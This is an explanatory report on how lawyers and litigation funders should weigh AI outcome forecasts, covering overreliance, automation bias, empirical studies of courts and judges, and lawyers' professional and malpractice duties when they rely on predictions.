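The lawyer can update the estimate with Bayes' rule, using the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing):

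New odds = old odds × (how often this happens in winning cases / how often it happens in losing cases)

If key witnesses recant five times as often in cases plaintiffs lose as in cases they win, a recantation lowers the plaintiff's odds of winning from 70/30 to 14/30, or a chance of about 32%. The chance would be 54% if the ratio were two and 19% if it were ten. The lawyer has to guess the ratio, but any plausible guess is better than keeping the 70%.

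Most of what lawyers know about a case is less dramatic. The client may come across well, the other side's lawyer may seem badly prepared, or a witness may be nervous. Many of the past cases behind the 70% estimate also had nervous witnesses, so it already accounts for ordinary problems like this. A lawyer who lowers the estimate for every nervous witness will be too pessimistic.

Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued in 1989 that this is a general problem. When clinicians could override a formula, they found too many exceptions, and more of their corrections were wrong than right. Suppose a tool picks the right winner in 75 of 100 cases, and 4 of its 25 mistakes are due to broken legs. A lawyer who overrides only those four predictions raises the total to 79. If the lawyer also sees broken legs in 16 ordinary cases and reverses those predictions, about 12 or 13 right answers become wrong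 and 3 or 4 wrong ones become right. The total falls to 70, which is worse than never overriding the tool. About seven false alarms are enough to cancel the benefit of the four correct overrides.

The evidence for this reply comes mainly from clinicians, and lawyers might be better or worse at spotting exceptions. It supports limiting overrides more than forbidding them. A firm could require the lawyer to name a specific fact, show that it is true, explain why the tool could not have taken it into account, and say how it would change the result. The recanted testimony would meet these requirements, but a feeling that the judge was sympathetic would not. If the firm also keeps the tool's original estimate, it can later check whether its overrides helped.

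### Following an authority that gives no reasons

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that apply to you by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment. For a funder, those reasons include everything that bears on whether the claimant will win and be able to collect. On this account, a funder is justified in deferring to a tool if following it leads to better funding decisions than judging the claims directly. This can vary by question, so deference might be justified on motions to dismiss but not on damages.

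Raz also argues that an authority's directive should replace a person's own assessment of the reasons it covers, not be added to it. Replacement works well for yes-or-no predictions. If the tool is right 75% of the time and the lawyer 60%, and their errors are unrelated, the tool will be right in two thirds of their disagreements. A funder with no other information should therefore side with the tool every time. Replacement works less well for probabilities, because a weighted average of the tool's and the lawyer's estimates can be more accurate than either. Raz was also mainly concerned with authorities that tell people what to do, such as governments, whereas a tool's estimate leaves the funder to decide what to do.

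People who let a tool's judgment replace their own can still reject its obvious errors. Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones with the example of adding up a long list of numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, even if only slightly. But a total could be off by thousands and no one would notice until they redid the sum. Similarly, a lawyer can reject an estimate based on the wrong docket or a repealed statute without forecasting the whole case again.

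The main objection to treating a tool as an authority is that it may give no reasons a lawyer can contest. If a colleague says a claim has a 70% chance of success, the lawyer can ask which precedents the estimate relies on and point out if one has been overruled. A bare percentage also lacks the explanation and caveats found in legal advice. As Medvedeva and McBride note, lawyers normally explain how the law applies to the client's facts, and they qualify their advice because the law may change or the court may not believe the client.

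Raz's test doesn't require an authority to explain itself, and a long record of accurate forecasts would be a good reason to trust a tool that gave no explanation. Few tools have such a record for the cases a funder sees. Without such a record, a tool's explanation is useful evidence about whether its analysis of the case is sound.

Knowing a tool's reasons also helps a lawyer avoid counting a fact twice. A lawyer who knows that the judge rarely sides with suppliers might lower the tool's 70% estimate to 60%. If the tool had already used the judge's record, the estimate should have stayed at 70%. A list of the tool's inputs would prevent this mistake, even without legal reasoning. A written explanation from a language model is less dependable because it may leave out the factors that produced the number.

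Medvedeva and McBride say that explanations based on law are essential for people who use a tool without a lawyer. They consider such explanations desirable but not essential for lawyers who use a tool as an additional aid, since lawyers should supply their own. This seems right if the lawyer weighs the estimate with other evidence, but a lawyer who simply adopts the estimate has no independent analysis with which to explain it.

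### Why the answer differs for lawyers and funders

The manufacturer's lawyer advises one client, knows facts that are missing from the tool's data and, most importantly, can change the outcome. A 70% forecast reflects what lawyers in similar cases did on average, but the manufacturer's lawyer can still choose to act differently.

Suppose the tool shows that plaintiffs with an expert witness win 60% of similar cases and those without one win 45%. Hiring an expert won't necessarily raise a plaintiff's chances by 15 percentage points, because plaintiffs with stronger cases may be more willing to pay for one. An accurate outcome forecast can therefore be a poor guide to strategy. Before advising a client to give up a claim because the tool puts its chance of success at 30%, the lawyer should ask whether finding a missing delivery record or a better witness could raise that figure.

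Control over a case can also make lawyers overconfident. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overestimated their chances when they thought they could influence the result. A lawyer who wants to raise the tool's estimate from 30% to 50% should be able to name the step that would add the 20 points. If the tool has a good record on such cases, it is sensible for most lawyers to start from its estimate and adjust it for facts and plans that meet this standard.

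A funder screening 1,000 applications has a better case for deferring to a tool. It can't influence most of these lawsuits, and it hasn't yet interviewed the witnesses. Much of its private information comes from claimants and their lawyers, who want the money and tend to overrate their own side. A few wrong rejections won't ruin the funder if the tool's decisions are better on average. It also makes enough decisions to learn whether its staff's overrides do more harm than good, provided it tracks some of the claims it rejects. At this stage, deferring should mean using the tool's scores after shrinking them toward the base rate.

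A funder about to commit $2 million to one claim, however, should weigh the tool's estimate alongside what it finds in its own investigation, as the lawyer does. With that much at stake, it can afford to read the emails and interview the warehouse manager, and what it learns may not appear in any court record. A funder with only ten large investments should do this for all of them, because it has too few cases for the tool's errors to average out.

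The funder is still less able than the lawyer to notice a decisive fact that the tool didn't take into account. The manufacturer's lawyer heard about the false shipping records directly from the manager, but the funder will learn of them only if someone tells it. Before relying on the tool's 70% estimate, the funder should ask the manufacturer and its lawyer in writing whether any witness has changed their account.

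## What overreliance is and whether it occurs

Suppose the funder asks, learns that the warehouse manager now says the goods left late, and still uses the tool's 70% estimate. This is overreliance, which means giving a tool's output more weight than its accuracy on the case at hand justifies. It would be overreliance even if the manufacturer won, because the test is what the funder knew, or could easily have found out, when it decided.

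Researchers measure the weight a person gives to advice by comparing that person's estimates before and after seeing it:

Weight given = (final estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate)

If the litigator starts at 50%, sees the tool's estimate of 70% and moves to 60%, the litigator has given the tool a weight of 0.5. The best weight depends on how accurate the tool is relative to the litigator. In the earlier example, the tool's typical error was half the litigator's and its best weight was 0.8, so 0.5 is too little. If the litigator's typical error were half the tool's, the best weight would be 0.2, and the same move would be overreliance.

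People's stated trust in a tool is a poor substitute for this measurement. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025), 1,019 people with legal or police experience forecast whether criminal defendants would commit another felony, and could revise their forecasts after seeing advice. One participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed their forecasts to match the algorithm's exactly. Another called algorithms good but gave them no weight. Frequent use is also poor evidence, because a firm can run a tool on every file and ignore most of its predictions.

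### When following a wrong forecast is a mistake

For a simple prediction of who will win, there are four possibilities:

| | Lawyer follows the tool | Lawyer overrides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | Right | Wrong, perhaps from relying too little |
| Tool wrong | Wrong, perhaps from relying too much | Right |

In the earlier example, the tool is right 75% of the time and the lawyer 60%, with unrelated errors. In 100 cases they will disagree about 45 times, and the tool will be right in 30 of those. A lawyer who always follows the tool makes 25 mistakes, including 15 that the lawyer's own judgment would have avoided. A lawyer who always followed their own judgment would avoid those 15 mistakes but make 30 others, so counting only the 15 makes following the tool look like overreliance.

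A lawyer who follows a good tool when it is wrong overrelies on it only if the lawyer had a way to tell that this forecast was unsafe. If 5 of the 15 files contained something like the manager's new account, the lawyer overrelied on the tool in those 5 cases, and the other mistakes resulted from a sensible policy of following it.

### Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without adequately checking it against other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as the funder did when it kept the 70%. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. For example, an analyst might never check whether the deadline for suing has passed, because the tool's report contains no warning. Errors of omission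 are harder to catch because the report contains nothing to disagree with.

Anchoring is the pull of a number on later estimates, whether a person or a tool produced it. An analyst who sees a 70% chance of winning before opening the file may estimate 65% when the file supports 50%. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, cites experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to anchoring, even by irrelevant numbers.

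An experimenter can separate the two effects by keeping the number fixed and changing only the label. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and let them correct the score. When it was too harsh, labelling the same score as AI-produced left the experts' final marks 22% further from the right one.

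The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, or giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm. Kennedy and colleagues found no sign of it. They gave participants the same advice but attributed it at random to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the participant. Most participants (79%) gave the advice less than half weight, but advice attributed to the algorithm received slightly more weight than advice attributed to the judge, and much more than advice attributed to the survey. The experiment measured how far participants moved their forecasts toward the advice but didn't measure whether this improved the forecasts, so it can't show whether they gave the algorithm too much weight or too little.

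Lawyers may behave differently when a tool requires them to change how they work. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the software's predictions were more accurate than theirs in a test. But they then used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentences. Some distrusted the software because it lacked information they had. Others were reluctant to change their routine or doubted that it would help. If the software would have improved their decisions, this was underreliance, and it harmed their clients.

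### Predictions in a Mexican labor court

The best field evidence that predictions influence litigants comes from Sadka and colleagues' experiment in a Mexico City court. Most cases there are claims for severance pay by workers who say their employers dismissed them. The researchers built a calculator from the records of finished cases (5,005 in the later phases). It used details such as the worker's pay, hours and length of service to predict how the case would end and how much the worker would collect. In randomly chosen cases, the parties at a hearing received the predictions on one sheet, and a member of the research team spent about five minutes explaining them.

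In the first phase, 6% of cases without a prediction settled on the day of the hearing, compared with about 11% of those with one. The whole effect came from hearings that the worker attended:

| Settled that day, worker present | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 19% | About 35% |
| Second phase | 27% | About 41% |

Workers attended only 18% of hearings. The prediction made no detectable difference when their lawyers attended without them. A leaflet that only advertised the court's free conciliation service had no effect, so the content of the predictions seems to have mattered.

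Three and a half years on, the prediction still had no effect in cases where the worker had been absent, even though the lawyers could have told their clients about it afterward and many cases did settle later. Sadka and colleagues infer that private lawyers didn't pass the information on. These lawyers typically took 30% of any recovery, and the median one surveyed had more than 30 cases in progress. A lawyer with that many cases can take a gamble on one of them, while a worker who has just lost a job may prefer a smaller sum now. Some lawyers may have found the sheet hard to explain, though the researchers think this unlikely because the sheet was simple.

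The researchers didn't control which workers came to the hearing, so those who came may have differed from the rest. The court assigned hearing times at random, and these times affected attendance. An analysis that used them to correct for possible differences between the groups gave similar results. The effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers, but the sample with public lawyers was small.

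The calculator influenced workers in the experiment, but this is overreliance only if the influence was greater than the tool's accuracy justifies. The workers started out far too optimistic. In the first two phases, plaintiffs gave themselves about an 80% chance of winning, while the calculator's average prediction was 41% in the first phase and 33% in the second. In a third phase, with workers who had not yet hired a lawyer, the average estimate was 89% before they saw the predictions and only six points lower afterward. If the calculator's average for them was also about 33%, their estimates moved only about a tenth of the way toward it. This rough comparison suggests that they relied on the calculator too little.

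People also didn't simply accept the printed amount. Only 29% of settlements in the group with predictions were within 25% of the calculator's figure, compared with 24% in the group without them. The extra settlements were mostly in cases that workers would otherwise have lost, which suggests that the typical worker who settled because of the prediction gained from it. Some workers may still have accepted too little because the calculator didn't account for a strength in their case, but we can't tell which ones because the experiment only compared groups.

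A forecast given only to the manufacturer's lawyer may never affect the manufacturer's own decision. Overreliance by clients and withholding by lawyers are separate risks, and reducing one can increase the other. A lawyer who withholds a bad forecast stops the client from relying on it too much, but also from using it at all.

### Experiments with law students

*Building a Better Lawyer*, a Harvard discussion paper by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), reports an experiment in which 206 law students had to find passages in a legal complaint and judge the complaint's quality. Some worked unaided, while others had a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, or both. Highlighting cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summaries made no difference, and the two together saved less time than highlighting alone.

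The result is encouraging for reading aids, but a 70% forecast is much harder to check than a highlighted passage. A student can read the passage and see whether it answers the question, while a lawyer may wait years to learn who won. A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, with about 100 law students, also tested legal reasoning and revision rather than forecasts.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given practicing lawyers deliberately wrong win probabilities or case valuations and measured how far they followed them. The study by Kennedy and colleagues is probably the nearest, but its participants forecast crimes, and fewer than half were lawyers or law students. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take finished cases that the participants don't know, attach accurate forecasts to some and wrong ones to others, and include in some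 files evidence that a careful reader would see contradicts the forecast. A control group would assess the same cases without a forecast.

### Judges and risk scores

There is far more research on judges who receive risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest overreliance. Their review was not exhaustive, and most of the studies come from American criminal courts.

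One of their main pieces of evidence is a randomized trial with 1,891 cases. The decision matched the recommendation 70% of the time, but the rate of wrong decisions was about the same with the score as without it. The 70% match can't show how much influence the score had, because many of those decisions would have been the same anyway. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) adds that the trial involved a single judge, who saw the score only in even-numbered cases.

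*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia changed their sentencing after the state introduced risk scores. But they also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, such as being more lenient toward young defendants, and there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. The scores' influence declined over time, whereas growing deference would have increased it.

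By contrast, a natural experiment on bail found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases (Albright, 2024). The study compared cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. If so, judges were responding to incentives and could have followed the recommendation without believing it was accurate.

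Funders may not resist forecasts the way judges often do. A judge has aims besides prediction, such as punishment and deterrence, and can accept a risk score but still decide against the recommendation. A funder puts the win probability directly into its calculation of expected gain. Funders have also usually chosen and paid for their tools, while legislators or court officials often impose risk scores on judges.

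In Raji and Liu's mathematical models of how reliance might change with experience, people rely on a tool more when they see its output more often, and less when they see it make mistakes. A funder that runs a tool on every application sees forecasts constantly but may not learn about the errors for years, so both effects would push it toward heavier reliance. Raji and Liu explored the models with simulations, and nobody has yet tested them on funders.

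Lawyers may also be selective about which forecasts they trust. Because advocates strongly favor their own side, a plaintiff's lawyer might accept a 70% forecast without question but look hard for reasons to reject a 30% one. The lawyer's average reliance could then look moderate even though they overrelied on every favorable forecast.

### Evidence from other fields

Automation bias is well documented outside law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis, and says its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments, one of them with a treatment that had no effect, in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence. Brain Lessons' *Why Does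 My Lawyer Brain Defer to A I?* quotes the researcher Philipp Brauner on a business simulation in which people kept relying on a support system despite errors they could clearly notice. So seeing a tool's mistakes doesn't always reduce reliance, although one of Raji and Liu's models assumes it does.

Abioye (2026), who manages a litigation product, reports that people in a Wharton study accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time when the answers were confident and plausible. This figure covers only cases where the AI was wrong, the bottom row of the table of four possibilities. To know how much of that acceptance was overreliance, one would also need to know how often the AI was right, how often people rejected its right answers, and whether they could have spotted the wrong ones.

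The evidence that lawyers are especially vulnerable is weaker. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that lawyers and judges are particularly prone to overreliance because they may see AI as fast and impartial, but it relies on examples rather than an experiment. In one example, a Turkish enforcement office preferred a model's rent calculation to undisputed documents. That is overreliance by any definition, because the office had better evidence available, but a single case can't show how common the problem is. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes a warning based on interviews with 16 senior leaders.

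Overreliance on outcome predictions is therefore plausible among lawyers and funders, but nobody has measured it. Automation bias in doctors is a good reason to check for it, but it may not occur, since some public defenders ignored a better predictor.

### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is to have people record their own estimate before they see the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced overreliance. It takes almost no effort, and the firm needs that first estimate to calculate how much weight the tool received. The risk is that people then give their own estimate too much weight. In the experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, everyone made a forecast before seeing the advice, and most then moved less than halfway toward it. A firm can avoid this by fixing the tool's weight in advance.

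According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarizes, explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A tool that links its forecast to a contract clause lets the lawyer read that clause, whereas a fluent paragraph about the strength of the manufacturer's position is much harder to check and may only make the 70% forecast more persuasive.

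Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two specialists reviewed AI summaries of legal complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced each summary cut their review time from 148 to 83 seconds per document, and they said they trusted the summaries more. Faster review and greater trust are an improvement only if reviewers still catch the errors, so making summaries easier to check isn't enough.

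There is little evidence on how lawyers respond to outcome forecasts that show a range instead of a single number, though showing a range seems sensible. An analyst could at least see from a range of 50% to 85% that the tool can't distinguish a close case from a strong one. But the analyst could also anchor on the range or treat it as a limit. The law firm Yetter Coleman (2026) repeats a claim, without data, that AI settlement ranges sometimes keep insurance adjusters from going beyond them. An adjuster who treats the top of a range as a ceiling has misunderstood it, because even a well-calibrated 80% range should miss the true value one time in five.

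Tools that give no forecast when their confidence is low could direct lawyers' attention to the cases that need it. Suppose a funder has 100 hours of lawyers' time for 200 claims, or half an hour per claim. If the tool gives no forecast for 40 claims and the lawyers read only those, they can spend two and a half hours on each. But if about 90% of the forecasts for the other 160 claims are right, about 16 wrong forecasts will get no human review. No one has convincingly tested this remedy with lawyers, and it could encourage errors of omission if people treat every forecast as a sign that the case is safe. The funder should still have someone read a random sample of the claims that received forecasts.

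The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. A tool that is right 70% of the time has about a 17% chance of getting its first five forecasts right. New users who see such a run may trust it far too much, and those who see two early failures may give up on it. Showing new users the tool's full record at the start would help, if that record exists for similar cases.

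### How review becomes approval by default

A funder can require a person to approve every decision and still get no real review. An analyst who has to clear 40 applications in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, which is enough to read the tool's report but not the contract, the letters and the client's account. According to a 2026 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, quoted in Brain Lessons, people with a heavy workload may focus on manual tasks and neglect the automated ones, so they notice errors late.

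Blame can have the same effect even when there is plenty of time. Suppose an analyst who overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong gets five times as much blame as one who follows it and is wrong. If *p* is the chance that the tool is wrong, an analyst who wants to minimize blame will override it only when:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 5

This means *p* must be above 5/6, or about 83%. An analyst who is 80% sure the forecast is wrong will still approve it. If both mistakes drew equal blame, the threshold would be 50%. Albright's finding about bail judges fits this pattern, since a recommendation makes a visible mistake easier to defend. A funder might weaken the effect by having the tool show a probability without "fund" or "decline" beside it.

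Requiring a specific, verified fact for every override prevents careless exceptions, but makes agreeing with the tool easier than overriding it. To offset this, the funder can also ask for written reasons in a random sample of approvals, and evaluate analysts on the accuracy of all their estimates rather than on their worst override.

A low override rate doesn't prove that review has failed, because a good tool should need few overrides. The funder can test its reviewers by adding files from finished cases to the queue, each with a wrong forecast and documents that clearly contradict it. If reviewers approve 17 of 20 such files, the funder has measured overreliance among its own staff without putting a client's claim at risk.

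## What lawyers owe clients when they use a prediction

A lawyer who relies too heavily on a forecast may break the profession's rules and may also have to compensate the client. A regulator can discipline the lawyer even if the client won. To recover money, a client who lost must prove that the lawyer was negligent and that the negligence caused the loss.

### The American rules

Most US states base their professional rules on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Five of them matter most when a lawyer uses a forecast:

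| Rule | What it requires | Applied to a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | The knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the case reasonably needs | Know what the tool counts as a win and how it has done on similar cases |
| 1.4, communication | Enough explanation for the client to make informed decisions | Tell the client how likely a loss is and how uncertain the estimate is |
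| 2.1, advice | Independent professional judgment and candor | Give the lawyer's own assessment, even if the tool disagrees |
| 5.1, supervising lawyers | Reasonable efforts by partners to see that the firm's lawyers follow the rules | Decide who may use which tool, and for what |
| 5.3, nonlawyer help | Similar efforts for paralegals and outside services | Train staff and investigate the vendor |

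A comment on Rule 2.1, in Washington Courts' *RPC 2.1 Advisor* (1985), entitles clients to "straightforward advice expressing the lawyer's honest assessment". If the tool gives the manufacturer a 70% chance but its lawyer believes the chance is 50%, a letter that reports only the 70% does not give the client that assessment.

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied the rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee said that how much a lawyer must check an output depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who has compared an AI tool's contract summaries with a sample of the contracts, and found them accurate, doesn't necessarily have to read the whole set.

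The committee also said that a lawyer must consult the client when a tool's output will influence a significant decision, and it gave evaluating possible litigation outcomes as an example. It reasoned that clients would want to know whether their lawyer is exercising independent judgment or deferring to a tool. An opinion on generative AI may not cover a purely statistical predictor, but clients have the same reason to want to know when their lawyer relies on one.

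### The rules in England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct imposes similar duties in broad terms. Solicitors must provide a competent service, remain accountable for work they supervise, and enable clients to make informed decisions about their options. The authority also regulates firms directly, whereas most US states discipline only individual lawyers. Direct regulation of firms matters here because the firm usually chooses and buys the prediction tools.

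In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on liability for harm caused by AI. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce expects professionals to investigate a system before using it for clients, especially if it is new or comes from an untested provider. They should make sure it has been tested enough for the task and be able to explain in broad terms how it works. A solicitor who enters confidential client information into an insecure system is highly likely to breach their duty. The statement isn't binding, but the taskforce notes that English judges adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

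Opinion 512 is more specific about outcome prediction than the taskforce's example for solicitors, which concerns document review. *AI for legal professionals*, a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld, suggests that forecasts could inform choices such as where to sue and when to settle, but it sets no standard for other lawyers.

### Checking a citation and checking a forecast

A lawyer can check within minutes whether a cited case exists, but has no way to look up the manufacturer's true chance of winning. Even the final result is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good, because a party correctly given an 80% chance of winning still loses one time in five.

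The committee's shortcut for contract summaries therefore doesn't work for forecasts, because a lawyer can check a sample of summaries in an afternoon but needs years of finished cases to check a tool's forecasts. The committee also suggested that a lawyer's experience with a tool may justify less checking. A critic in National Law Review objects that this suggestion conflicts with the committee's own description of AI as "a rapidly moving target", because the tool may have changed since the lawyer last used it. The objection is stronger for forecasts, where a lawyer's experience may consist of a few remembered successes with an older version.

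A lawyer can still check a good deal before relying on a forecast:

1. **Inputs:** whether the tool has the right docket, parties and claims, and the version of the law that applies.
2. **Definition and record:** what the tool counts as a win, and how well it has done on similar cases.
3. **Missing facts:** whether the lawyer knows something decisive that the tool doesn't.
4. **Stability:** whether the estimate changes when the lawyer runs the tool again or rewords the summary of the facts.
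5. **Margin for error:** how far the estimate could fall before the advice would change.

The last check needs only arithmetic, and it shows how much the others matter in a particular case.

### A refused settlement

Suppose a prediction tool gives a client an 80% chance of winning $1 million. The defendant offers $400,000, and a trial would cost the client another $100,000. The lawyer advises refusing, the client agrees, and the jury finds for the defendant.

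If the forecast was right, refusing was worth more than the offer on average:

0.8 × $1 million − $100,000 = $700,000

Refusing is worth more on average whenever the chance of winning is above 50%, so it would still be the better option on average if the tool's estimate were nearly 30 points too high. A company that would have to close without the $400,000 might still sensibly accept it. Under Model Rule 1.2, the client decides whether to settle, so the lawyer has to find out what a loss would mean for the business.

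If this client sues for negligence, the court will look mainly at how the lawyer arrived at the advice. The ABA takes a similar approach to discipline. In the introduction to its rules, included in *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*, it calls for judging lawyers on the facts as they stood at the time and recognizes that lawyers often have to act on incomplete evidence.

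*Clark County Fire District No. 5 v. Bullivant Houser Bailey PC* (Maxa, 2014), a Washington appeal, shows how a court treats a lawyer's own estimates of the chance of winning. Four women had sued a fire district for sex discrimination and harassment. The district's lawyer, Richard Matson, estimated what each could recover and multiplied it by his estimate of her chance of winning. For one, a 65% chance of $249,000 came to $162,000. He put the settlement value of all four claims at $370,000 but warned that it could be as much as 50% higher. The plaintiffs demanded about $8.5 million, and the insurer paying for the defense decided to offer nothing. The jury awarded more than $3.2 million.

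The valuation was so low mainly because of Matson's damages estimates. Even if he had given all four women a 100% chance of winning, the total would have been only $741,000, less than a quarter of the verdict. A lawyer who used a perfect tool's win probabilities but kept those damages estimates would have made nearly the same mistake.

The trial judge dismissed the district's negligence claim because it concerned matters of judgment. The appeals court revived most of it and set out what it called the attorney judgment rule. A lawyer who makes a decision in good faith isn't liable for it if:

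1. the decision was within the range of reasonable alternatives, and
2. the lawyer took reasonable care in reaching it.

The court said that the result of a case is generally irrelevant to whether the lawyer was careless. But three experts criticized how Matson reached his valuation, saying that he lacked experience of discrimination cases, misunderstood the law, and failed to consult past verdicts and other objective data. The court didn't find Matson negligent, but this criticism was enough to let a jury decide whether he was. Matson also had evidence in his favor, because the insurer's representative said that the mediator put the average settlement value at about $85,000 per plaintiff, or $340,000 in total, which is close to Matson's figure.

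Many other states protect lawyers' professional judgment, often under the name "judgmental immunity". The Florida Supreme Court, quoted in *4-7 Judgmental Immunity*, explained that a lawyer doesn't guarantee the outcome of a case, but it made the protection depend on good faith and diligent inquiry.

### Whether an unexamined score counts as judgment

A lawyer who copied the 80% into a letter without checking it would have trouble meeting the second part of Washington's test. Many careful lawyers might have advised refusing $400,000, so the advice itself could be within the reasonable range. But the lawyer did not do the research needed for an informed judgment, and a high score or a well-known vendor is no substitute for that research.

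Relying on a tool can be an informed judgment. Lawyers rely on accountants and medical experts without redoing their work, and a lawyer who has examined a tool's record can have good reasons to give its estimate a lot of weight. A lawyer who does so should be able to explain why the tool suits the case and how they looked for facts it had missed.

A careless lawyer may still owe the client nothing, because in Washington the client must also prove that the case would have ended better without the negligence. If a proper review would have cut the estimate from 80% to 60%, refusing the offer would still have been worth $500,000 on average, and a careful lawyer might have given the same advice. If the review would instead have uncovered a witness who had changed their account, and the true chance was about 30%, refusing was worth only $200,000, less than the $400,000 offer. A client who can prove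 that they would have accepted the offer has then lost that $400,000 and the $100,000 they spent on the trial.

A note written before the trial would help the lawyer in either situation. It should record the tool's estimate, the lawyer's own estimate, the checks the lawyer made and the advice the client received. Without such a note, a jury that already knows the client lost has to reconstruct what a careful lawyer would have thought before the trial.

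Such lawsuits are unusual. According to *Settlement Malpractice*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, fewer than 1% of reported malpractice cases concern lawyers' conduct or advice on settlement, and clients rarely win those cases. The risk of a lawsuit therefore gives lawyers little incentive to check forecasts, so clients depend more on firms' own procedures.

### What the client needs to hear

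A lawyer can make a reasonable forecast and still be liable for not telling the client how uncertain it was. In *Wood v. McGrath, North, Mullin & Kratz*, the Nebraska Supreme Court accepted that lawyers have no duty to predict accurately how unsettled law will develop, but held that they can be liable for failing to tell a client that the law relevant to a settlement is unsettled. Similarly, the highest court in Massachusetts held a firm liable for not warning clients that the law might turn out differently from its gift tax advice, even though the advice was reasonable when the firm gave it.

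English law may allow lawyers to say less. In *Moy v Pettman Smith (a firm) and another*, a man sued a health authority over the treatment of his broken leg, but his solicitors failed to get key medical evidence in time. At the door of the court, his barrister told him she was hopeful that the judge would admit it late, but didn't tell him she thought the chances were 50/50. He refused an offer of £150,000 and ended up with £120,000, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Barrister's negligence*.

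The trial judge cleared the barrister. The Court of Appeal then held her 25% liable, as Willis (2005) reports in *Mike Willis explains why barristers can keep their reasoning quiet*. In 2005 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, cleared her again. It looked at the substance of her advice and held that she didn't have to explain all her reasoning. The decision is less helpful to a lawyer who has had a tool's report for weeks, because that lawyer has time to explain it.

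Whatever minimum the law sets, a client choosing between a $400,000 offer and a trial needs to know more than the forecast of an 80% chance of winning. The lawyer could explain that about one in five clients with that forecast would lose even if it is right, that the true chance of winning may well be lower, and that a loss would leave the client $500,000 worse off than accepting the offer. The lawyer should also tell the client which important facts the tool didn't have.

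### Ignoring an accurate tool

Suppose the tool gave the client a 20% chance of winning. The lawyer believed it was 70%, advised refusing the $400,000 offer and never mentioned the forecast. At 20%, a trial was worth only $100,000 on average.

The lawyer was free to disagree with the tool's forecast, and a specific fact missing from its data would have been a good reason. Disagreeing out of general confidence is much harder to defend, because lawyers often overrate their own cases. Not telling the client about the forecast is even riskier if the tool has a good record, because a client deciding on an offer would want to know that a credible estimate contradicted the lawyer's view.

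It is harder to say when a lawyer would be negligent for not using a prediction tool. The UK taskforce accepts that failing to use AI can be negligent if a reasonable professional of the same rank and specialism would have used it. One of its examples, reported in Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, is a radiologist who doesn't use a reasonably priced system that is extremely effective at finding tumors. Outcome prediction tools may be affordable, but few have a comparable record of effectiveness.

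Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that, under English law, professionals aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts and that stands up to logical analysis. Many responsible litigators still value cases without a prediction tool, so most lawyers who do the same probably aren't negligent. That could change if accurate tools become common.

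Professionals can't always defend themselves by showing that they followed common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices. A client who sues a lawyer for not using an outcome prediction tool would have to prove that the tool was reliable enough to act on, as the weather warnings were.

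A claim that a lawyer should have consulted a prediction tool would be most plausible if the tool would have forecast near-certain defeat, the kind of forecast that the model by Lera and colleagues nearly always got right. If a commercial tool had such a record on similar cases, a lawyer who advised refusing a good offer without consulting it would find it hard to justify that omission. A middling forecast would probably not have changed the advice. The client might also have a simpler argument, that the lawyer should have consulted past verdicts. The experts in the fire district case criticized Matson for not doing so.

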